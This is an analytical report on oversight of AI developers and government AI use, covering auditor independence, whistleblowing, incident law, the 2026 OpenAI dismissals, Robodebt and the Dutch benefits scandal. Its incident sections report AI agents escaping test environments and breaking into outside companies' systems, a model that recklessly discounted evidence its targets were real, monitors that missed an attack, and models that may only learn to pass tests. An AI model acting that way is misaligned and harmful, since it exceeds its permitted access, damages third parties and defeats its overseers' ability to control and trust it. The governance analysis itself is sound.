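Accenture, a consulting firm, raises more familiar doubts about independence. It earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients. It would be awkward for Accenture to tell those clients that Claude was unsafe. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system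 for funding independent evaluation.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether it matters who picks and pays an auditor comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state already required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor measured the plant's air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator, which could order the plant to close. Since the plant chose and paid the auditor, an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

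The researchers worked with the regulator for two years. They took 473 plants and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a plant could not reward or punish them.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
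- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time were more honest under the new ones, which suggests that the problem was the old rules rather than a few dishonest people.

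Pollution from the plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary), and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The reduction was modest, but the researchers changed only the auditing, not the pollution limits. They tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Gujarat adopted similar reforms statewide in 2015.

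### What carries over to AI

Stan reports that the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor, whom it should hire by 31 December 2026. The same arrangement failed in Gujarat. Governments or the companies together could instead pay into a common fund and let an independent board choose the auditors, much as the US Senate proposed for credit ratings in 2010.

Random assignment would be harder because few organisations are qualified. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an expert on biological weapons cannot take over a study of deceptive models. The board could still draw at random from the two or three qualified candidates in each field, which would stop a developer from choosing the friendliest evaluator.

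Back-checks would suit AI tests well. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tests on a model and misreports 20 of them. If a second team repeats 20 tests chosen at random, it has a nearly 90% chance of picking at least one that was misreported. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same settings. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so the team should repeat each test many times and compare failure rates.

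But auditors in Gujarat had an agreed measure. Two competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and the law sets a limit. Galdon Clavell and colleagues count at least 74 competing lists of AI risks, and most of these lists do not explain how to test for the risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on the existing tests may only have learned to pass them. Cotra also notes that companies seldom make claims about risk precise enough to verify.

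A back-check would therefore expose an auditor who lied about a failure rate, as the Gujarat auditors did about dust. It would be less able to expose dishonesty in a judgement like METR's estimate of research speed. In METR's own analysis, the part of that estimate based on benchmarks ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on reasonable choices of method, so a second team's estimate of 1.3 would not show that METR had lied.

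For questions like this, it would help more to give two teams the same access, have them work separately, and publish both answers with the reasons for any difference. The developer should also set its thresholds in advance, as at a release gate. Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether to describe a figure like 1.97 as less than two, even though they had read the same private report.

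## Handling staff warnings and incidents

Outside evaluators examine an agreed set of questions. People who work with a model every day are often the first to notice problems outside that set, such as a test that nobody is monitoring.

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, found this exchange in a letter from House Democrats, who took it from The New York Times. If the account is right, the warning reached people who could act on it, but the problem was that they also wanted the launch.

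### From a warning to a repair

Staff need a way to report a danger without going through the managers whose deadlines it threatens. In a company with three lines of defence, the report could go to the chief risk officer or the head of internal audit, and serious cases should also go straight to a board committee. The company has to protect whoever makes the report against dismissal and against slower penalties, such as dull projects or a missed promotion.

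Somebody then has to reply to the warning in writing by a fixed date, explaining what they found and what they will do. Otherwise warnings accumulate without action. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* describes this as a known weakness of central risk teams. If the employee thinks the reply is poor, a second person outside the product team should review it.

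After an incident, someone who did not run the failed activity should investigate. The investigator should secure the logs, establish what each person knew and when, and look for earlier causes even after finding the final mistake. Every repair should have an owner, a deadline and a test, and should stay open until someone other than the owner has run the test.

OpenAI did something like this last step in October. It ran its new monitors over a replay of the Hugging Face attack, and they raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach, as Constantin reports. This is better evidence than a promise to monitor more closely. But engineers who build a monitor after an attack know what that attack looked like, so an attack they have not seen would be a harder test.

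### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report near misses. Few trusted the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong. NASA's analysts read the report, remove the names, and send an alert to the FAA, an airline or a manufacturer if the danger looks urgent. They also put the anonymous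 reports in a public database.

To encourage reporting, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives the penalty for a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule, as long as the pilot reported the incident within ten days and has had no violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Frontier developers have no equivalent of the neutral recipient or the limited immunity. An engineer who accidentally connects a test to the internet has to report the mistake to an employer who can dismiss them. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to tell one another about vulnerabilities and threats, but the companies decide what to pass on, as United did in 1974. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that models had escaped from test environments. An early anonymous report could have helped the others look for this shared fault.

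The aviation system would need changes to work for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same approach, so removing a name hides who wrote a report, but a description of an unusual training run could identify both the company and the team. The analysts would also need to protect trade secrets. The aviation system only collects and passes on information, and NASA cannot order a repair, so an AI version would still need someone with the duty to act on the reports.

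### What the law protects and requires

In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for stronger protection against retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). That summer, anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the US securities regulator, and Whistleblower Network News reported that senators asked the company about agreements that might have stopped employees from reporting risks to regulators. The law has changed considerably since then.

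| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main laws | SB 53 | RAISE Act; general labour law | AI Act; Whistleblower Directive |
| Whom the law protects | Frontier developers' employees whose work covers the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and some contractors | Workers, former workers, job applicants, contractors and others |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A suspected breach of the AI Act |
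| To whom | The attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | A supervisor or public body | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases |
| Protection in force | 1 January 2026 | Already in force under labour law | 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
| Who must report incidents | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; providers of high-risk systems |
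| Recipient and deadline | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | An office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | The EU's AI Office and national authorities for general-purpose models, without undue delay |
| Incident duty in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models; the main high-risk rules follow from December 2027 |

SB 53 comes closest to prescribing the steps described above. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must give the covered employees an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports and responses to directors at least quarterly. If an employee proves that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

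However, this protection does not cover an engineer on another team who discovers the same danger, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so staff in New York depend on the state's labour law. In the EU, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days, and generally give feedback within three months.

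The definitions of an incident leave a larger gap. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" is one of four things: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after the developer loses control of a model; or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that breaks into another company and injures nobody might therefore count only if it also deceived its developer in this way, outside a test meant to bring out such deception.

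Signatories of the EU Code of Practice promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning that a model was involved. But a company that does not monitor its models may learn this late, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack, which would delay the start of the five days.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Neither side disputes these facts.

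OpenAI says publicly that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company gave no details of the violations, and Forlini notes that it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

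Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a more specific account from The Wall Street Journal. After a September article described a new design in the Astra model that made its reasoning less visible, OpenAI looked for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, and found that some of the chats used disappearing messages.

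The researchers deny leaking anything. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they were not the source of the article and did not know who was. They added that it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that nobody can monitor. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

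- Korbak was told that the problem was the way he communicated with METR. By his account, OpenAI gave no examples and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning visible. The letter maintains that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
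- Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported it within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

OpenAI did not forbid all contact with outsiders, and had let both METR and Redwood examine internal records of the attack. The two sides disagree about what the three researchers shared, through which channel, and whether anyone had authorised it. Korbak and colleagues concede that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that the policies were clear. Because the messages disappeared, neither side can use them to prove what the researchers did or did not disclose.

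This does not show who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it cannot publish without revealing secrets or private messages. It could still have given each researcher written reasons, or let the board committee check the evidence before the dismissals. If the committee did so, OpenAI has not announced it.

SB 53 might not help these safety researchers much. It probably covers them, and it would protect warnings to their superiors if they reasonably believed the warnings concerned a catastrophic risk. But METR and Redwood are not on its list of people and bodies to whom employees can safely report. A company can therefore invite an evaluator in and still punish an employee for what they tell the evaluator, unless the evaluator's contract or another law prevents it.

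### The 2026 test incidents

Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which its models entered outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that its own models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real. UK government testers reported a separate case.

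Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a judgement against its own models. But the four disclosures were spread over six weeks, and a director should ask why. Either the company kept searching its records after the first case, which would be a good sign, or the first search was too narrow. A director should also ask who now confirms before each test that the environment has no route to the internet. If the person who built the environment also checks it, the same mistake can happen again. METR's access to Anthropic's internal tools might help someone notice the next misconfiguration but does not fix it.

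OpenAI, which first disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, was more open with outsiders about the incident than Anthropic was in that assessment. According to a letter from Rep. Greg Casar's office, OpenAI gave a technical talk on 6 August and published an account of the incident on 26 August, the same day as METR's findings. However, METR and Redwood themselves called their investigation brief. In a letter of 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) had already raised OpenAI's apparent failure to detect the attack as it happened.

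Meta and Google had similar incidents. Mascellino notes that Meta disclosed a test in which a model got outside its environment, and in September The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. OpenAI's incident is easier to learn from because it received far more outside investigation than either, even though it makes OpenAI look worse.

Rep. Greg Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on 10 August. On 2 September, Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called both replies insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. Full logs of a successful attack could teach other attackers, which is a decent reason to keep them from the public, but less of a reason to keep them from a regulator or an investigator who has agreed to protect them. In his later letter, Casar makes the stronger complaint that OpenAI's reply of 31 August left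 out the two employees' earlier warnings. An investigation that ignores the warnings before an attack will lead to changes in the network settings but not in how decisions are made.

### Open dissent and the need for secrecy

The case for secrecy is stronger at a frontier developer than at most companies, because a stolen design could help a less careful rival or a hostile government build a dangerous model. The threat is real. The Free Press Journal notes that weeks before the dismissals, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room. Embedded evaluators also depend on confidentiality, because no company will open its records to them if it expects leaks. Employees see only part of the picture, and one who decides alone that a secret is safe to share may be wrong. A company that left such decisions to each employee would have no security policy. Woo and Palazzolo reported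 in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

Supporters of open dissent can cite the warnings that OpenAI's executives rejected. Internal channels eventually lead to people who want to ship the product, and some dangers are too new for anyone inside to judge without outside experts. A vague rule also silences far more people than are punished under it. If staff don't know which conversation led to three colleagues losing their jobs, the cautious response is to stop talking to evaluators altogether, even about things the company wants evaluators to know.

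Both arguments are good, but they mostly concern different kinds of information. An evaluator can usually learn that a company does not monitor its tests without learning how it trains its models. The company can write down which outside organisations staff may speak to and about what, give staff a secure channel that keeps a record, and ban disappearing messages for this work. Staff should also be able to take a concern to the board committee or a regulator without permission. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on working with outside organisations, and the company said in its memo that it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations, so this part of the dispute should be possible to settle.

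Before a company dismisses someone who investigates its failures, a person who does not report to the chief executive should review the evidence and confirm that the company would treat any other employee the same way. This would delay a justified dismissal by a few days, but the company can suspend the employee's access in the meantime to protect its secrets.

### Telling a quiet organisation from a safe one

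A board that receives no warnings cannot tell from that alone whether the company is safe or its staff are afraid to report problems. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied medication errors in eight hospital units and found higher rates of detected errors in the units with better nursing leadership. She had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors, but their nurses were apparently less afraid to discuss them. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is a good reason not to reward managers for a low number of reports.

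Working backwards from incidents is more useful. Suppose a developer had 20 incidents last year, and an investigator asks the staff involved, in confidence, whether anyone had noticed the problem beforehand. In 12 cases somebody had, but in only three of those did they report it. The board can then ask why the other nine employees kept quiet. It should also find out what happened to the three reports, because if managers ignored them, the other nine may have had good reason to think reporting was pointless.

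Directors can compare the later pay, promotions and departures of people who spoke up with those of similar colleagues. The numbers will be small, so the committee should also read individual cases. Someone independent of management should interview everyone who leaves a safety team. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Senior people from other parts of the company left too, so the departures alone are not evidence of a safety problem, though exit interviews might reveal one.

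Public disagreement is another clue to whether staff feel able to speak up. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees who signed a petition in July for ways to slow down the most advanced AI, which suggests that many of them were not afraid to differ from their employer. If far fewer were willing to sign something similar after October, the board should not assume that the rest had stopped worrying.

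## Arranging oversight in government agencies

People cannot go elsewhere when an agency decides on their visa or welfare payment, and some agencies can also fine them or take money from their wages. In return, public law gives them rights that a company's customers usually lack. An agency may do only what the law authorises, it often has to give reasons for a decision, and the person affected can usually appeal.

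An agency cannot honestly explain its decisions if it does not understand the software it uses to make them. In 2017 a federal judge let teachers in Houston, Texas, pursue a legal challenge to performance scores that could get them fired. A private company kept the formula secret, so the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores for mistakes. Agencies depend heavily on such suppliers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which US agencies reported who developed them.

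An agency also has no board of directors. Its head answers to a minister or president, and the legislature can question the agency's conduct. Most legislatures have their own auditor, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in the US. Agencies neither choose nor pay the GAO, so it lacks the conflict of interest that led Gujarat's auditors to report false readings. But the GAO can only make recommendations, and legislators from the governing party may not want to push for changes that would embarrass a minister.

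### The US federal arrangement

The Office of Management and Budget memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets the AI rules for most US agencies and requires each agency to have a chief AI officer. On 3 April 2025 it replaced a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024, but it kept most of the earlier structure.

| Who | Main duties | Position |
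|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Promotes AI, keeps the inventory, tracks high-impact uses, grants waivers | Senior official, who may hold another post such as chief information officer |
| Governance board, in large agencies | Coordinates decisions about AI | The agency's deputy head chairs it; members include legal, privacy and civil rights staff |
| Independent reviewer | Looks for gaps in the impact assessment | Works for the agency but had no part in developing the system |
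| Official who accepts the risk | Signs the impact assessment | "Lowest appropriate level" |

The official who signs for a risky system is close to being its risk owner, and OMB encourages agencies to choose the official accountable for the programme's results. But an official at the lowest appropriate level may find it hard to refuse a system that the agency head wants.

The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes AI used for hiring federal staff, detecting benefit fraud or identifying criminal suspects. For high-impact AI, an agency must:

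- test the system before use, even if the supplier withholds the code
- write an impact assessment and have an independent colleague review it
- monitor the system's performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback

Agencies had a year to follow these practices or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. Only the officer can waive a practice, and only if it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

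### What the inventories show

In the 2025 inventories, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 as high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of these, according to Government Executive (2026). Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some required information about testing, monitoring or appeals. The missing information does not prove that agencies skipped the work. They began publishing the inventories in January 2026, before the deadline of 3 April.

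Agencies' compliance after the deadline was mixed. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the risk information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from operation. NASA still had no independent review of its only high-impact use. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not published an update.

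GAO's reports suggest that some inventories also omit whole systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the tax agency's inventory was incomplete and that staff cuts had left the agency without enough skilled people to support new AI tools. Of the 126 active uses the agency listed in June 2025, 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or were research projects. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory only in March 2026, although Congress made publication mandatory in 2022 (FedScoop).

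Waivers are rare. FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the Energy Department did not class as high-impact. Agencies avoid the minimum practices far more often by deciding that a system is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the inventories contain 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but agencies decided were not. Many agencies argued that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

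Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that flags suspicious claims, and a caseworker makes each final decision. The agency can argue that none of the seven practices apply because the model only informs the caseworker, even if the caseworker nearly always agrees with it. OMB's text does not require this reading. It refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have several, and it states that AI can be high-impact even when a person oversees it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process.

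In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management gave agencies more reason to adopt the narrow reading. It advised them that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer guidance but objected that an AI's summary of a candidate can strongly influence who gets the job (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). The exemption depends on careful review, which experiments suggest people often fail to provide. Agencies may also lack the staff for it. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department official who said his agency no longer had the resources.

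### One officer with two jobs

*Federal agencies tap chief AI officers* (Axios, 2024) describes how the Biden administration created the post of chief AI officer with a double role. The Trump administration shifted the emphasis, with an April 2025 White House fact sheet calling the officers "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy (MeriTalk).

Combining the jobs has practical advantages. Programme managers have a reason to talk early to someone who can help them get a system working, and might avoid someone who can only stop it. Many chief AI officers are also their agency's chief information officer or chief data officer. Denise Zheng of Accenture Federal Services, a government contractor, argued in Nextgov/FCW's *Industry's take on the chief artificial intelligence officer role* (2024) that holding two posts makes officers more effective at first because colleagues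 already know them.

The objection is that the officer who keeps the list of high-impact systems is also under pressure to get more systems into use, which is easier when systems are left off the list. The officer may also have little power to resist that pressure. Jules Polonetsky, a former chief privacy officer at technology companies, warned in Axios' *A chief privacy officer's view of CAIOs* (2024) that such posts "can just be for show" without staff, tools and authority.

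Where Brookings could match entries from one year to the next, 85% of the uses that agencies had considered risky in 2024 were still on the high-impact list in 2025, so the inventories do not show widespread abuse. But agencies had downgraded 32 uses, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. OMB put its tightest controls on waivers, which agencies rarely use, and much looser ones on classification. When an official decides that a system is not high-impact, the official only has to notify the chief AI officer in writing, and the agency has to publish a summary.

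An agency could leave both jobs with one officer if someone else checked the classifications. The privacy and civil rights officials on the governance board are good candidates because they gain nothing from faster adoption. They would need the power to put a system back on the list. The agency's inspector general could also test a sample of exclusions each year.

### Arrangements in four other countries

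Australia, Canada, the UK and the Netherlands emphasise different parts of the problem.

Australia's policy focuses on making individuals accountable. Since September 2024 it has required most national agencies to appoint officials accountable for carrying out the policy and to publish a statement on how they use AI. A second version took effect in December 2025 and phased in requirements to have an accountable owner for each significant use of AI, an impact assessment, and an internal register that outsiders cannot read.

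Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. Before using a system, an agency answers a questionnaire about the system's possible harms and safeguards. The score puts the system on one of four levels, and strong safeguards can reduce the score by 15%. Agencies score their own systems, which is a weakness of the process. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. Systems at the highest level also need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

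The agency must publish the assessment. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes this as more rigorous than US practice, but praises a 2016 French law most highly. That law requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has automated a decision about them, and lets people appeal to a human reviewer.

The UK and the Netherlands concentrate on public registers of algorithms. The UK made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but by January 2025 it held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The Dutch register opened in December 2022. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies. Only 5% of the systems appeared in the register, and the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them.

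| Country | Who answers for a system | What the public can see | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Accountable officials, and an owner for each significant use | A statement from each agency | No public list of all systems |
| Canada | A senior official in the programme | Impact assessments, and a register since 2025 | About 400 systems in the register, but only a few dozen assessments |
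| Netherlands | The agency that uses it | A register of algorithms | 5% of the AI systems found in 2024 |
| UK | An owner named in the department's record | A register of algorithms | 33 records in January 2025 |

The Canadian gap is partly legitimate, because many registered systems play no part in decisions about individuals. The British and Dutch registers have also grown since these counts. Even so, the early figures are a reason not to rely on agencies to register systems when they face no consequences for failing to do so. A simple remedy would be to refuse funding for any unregistered system.

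### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government demanded repayment of welfare debts that many people did not owe. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office usually knew only people's yearly earnings. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 evenly, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. People had to pay the debt unless they could disprove it, which sometimes required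 payslips from years earlier.

Officials in the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, designed the scheme in 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, advised that averaging did not comply with it. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention the need for legislation. Cabinet approved it, and the government expected to save more than A$1 billion.

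The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent because she knew Morrison wanted to pursue it. Morrison rejected the findings about him.

Warnings were frequent once the letters went out. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told senior managers in early 2017 that the debts were wrong. That March, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal this or Carney's later rulings. An appeal would have led to a public decision, but first-stage rulings were private, so other people with the same kind of debt never heard of them. Carney's appointment was not renewed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman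 investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was legal, and the commission found that the two departments had misled the Ombudsman. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, but the Department of Social Services left the advice in draft.

In November 2019, the government conceded a case brought by Deanna Amato with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. A Federal Court judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had taken their own lives after being pursued for debts.

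Taxpayers bore most of the consequences. The government repaid the money, settled a class action for A$112 million and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. No minister lost office over the scheme. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had together breached the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not punish those who had left.

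### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefits. A parliamentary committee led by Chris van Dam investigated in 2020 and called its report *Ongekend onrecht*, "unprecedented injustice".

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If proof was missing for even a small part of this share, the tax authority reclaimed the whole benefit. A parent with a missing receipt for €200 might owe €10,000. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax authority interpreted it in the harshest way, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the law had allowed smaller repayments.

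Dutch ministers intensified the search for fraud in 2013, after gangs had obtained benefits for people in Bulgaria who were not entitled to them. A ministerial committee chaired by the prime minister, Mark Rutte, directed the effort, which was supposed to pay for itself through the money it recovered. When a childminding agency came under suspicion, a special team stopped payments to all the parents who used it before establishing whether any of them had cheated.

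The tax authority also used a model that learned from past cases and gave each application a risk score. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores. The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its indicators, and the data protection authority later judged this discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the staff did not know why an application had received a high score.

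Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in October 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families and also recommended compensation. Officials took years to act. During that time two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions and often got incomplete answers.

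Van Dam's committee blamed the cabinet, the tax authority, the courts and parliament. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, had already resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. Rutte won the election two months later and remained prime minister. Prosecutors decided not to bring criminal charges against the tax authority. By 2025 the government had recognised about 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000, or €1.2 billion before any further damages. Palmen became the junior minister for compensation in December 2024.

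### The software or the institution

Robodebt involved no machine learning. Anyone could reproduce a debt with a calculator and see from the legislation that a yearly average did not establish what the law required. A more accurate or explainable system would not have helped, because the departments already understood the method and had advice that it was unlawful. The fault lay mainly with an institution that had promised savings and then treated each warning as a threat to them.

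The automation also contributed to the harm, because it removed the staff who used to check discrepancies before the department claimed a debt. The number of people the department contacted rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. A few hundred caseworkers using the same unlawful method would have done less harm, and some might have refused to use it.

Technology contributed more to the harm in the Dutch case. People wrote the all-or-nothing rule and decided to punish whole groups of parents, but the model helped determine whom to investigate and singled out foreigners. People also chose to include citizenship when they designed the model, but because it gave a score without reasons, the discrimination was harder for staff and parents to notice.

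M-25-21 might not have covered either system. Its definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which would exclude Robodebt. The Dutch model did learn from data, but it only selected files for staff to examine, so an agency could have argued that it was not a principal basis for any decision. Canada's directive is better in this respect because it covers simple rule-based software and software that only assists an official. It also requires agencies to consult their lawyers from the start.

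Australia's officials did consult lawyers, but left their advice out of the proposal. When a system makes or supports decisions about individuals, an agency should therefore have to give its legal advice on that system to someone who does not depend on the agency's minister, such as the legislature's auditor. The agency should also report how many appeals it loses and why. If it repeatedly loses on the same point, it should have to stop using the method or appeal to a court that publishes its decisions.

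## Checking that the structure exists and is used

Robodebt ran for four years in a government that had in-house lawyers, an ombudsman and an appeals tribunal. Anyone who checked only that these bodies existed would have found nothing missing. A better check would establish whether the organisation has put its structure in writing, whether people are doing the work, and whether the structure has ever changed a decision. Outsiders can often check the first from published documents. The second takes more investigation, and the third usually requires the organisation's own records.

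### What the safety frameworks promise

In a study at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and weighted each one. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, a higher score for a firm promise than for vague wording, and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

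Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately high, so comparing the companies with one another is more informative than judging each score on its own. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework matching the best company on each criterion would score 54%.

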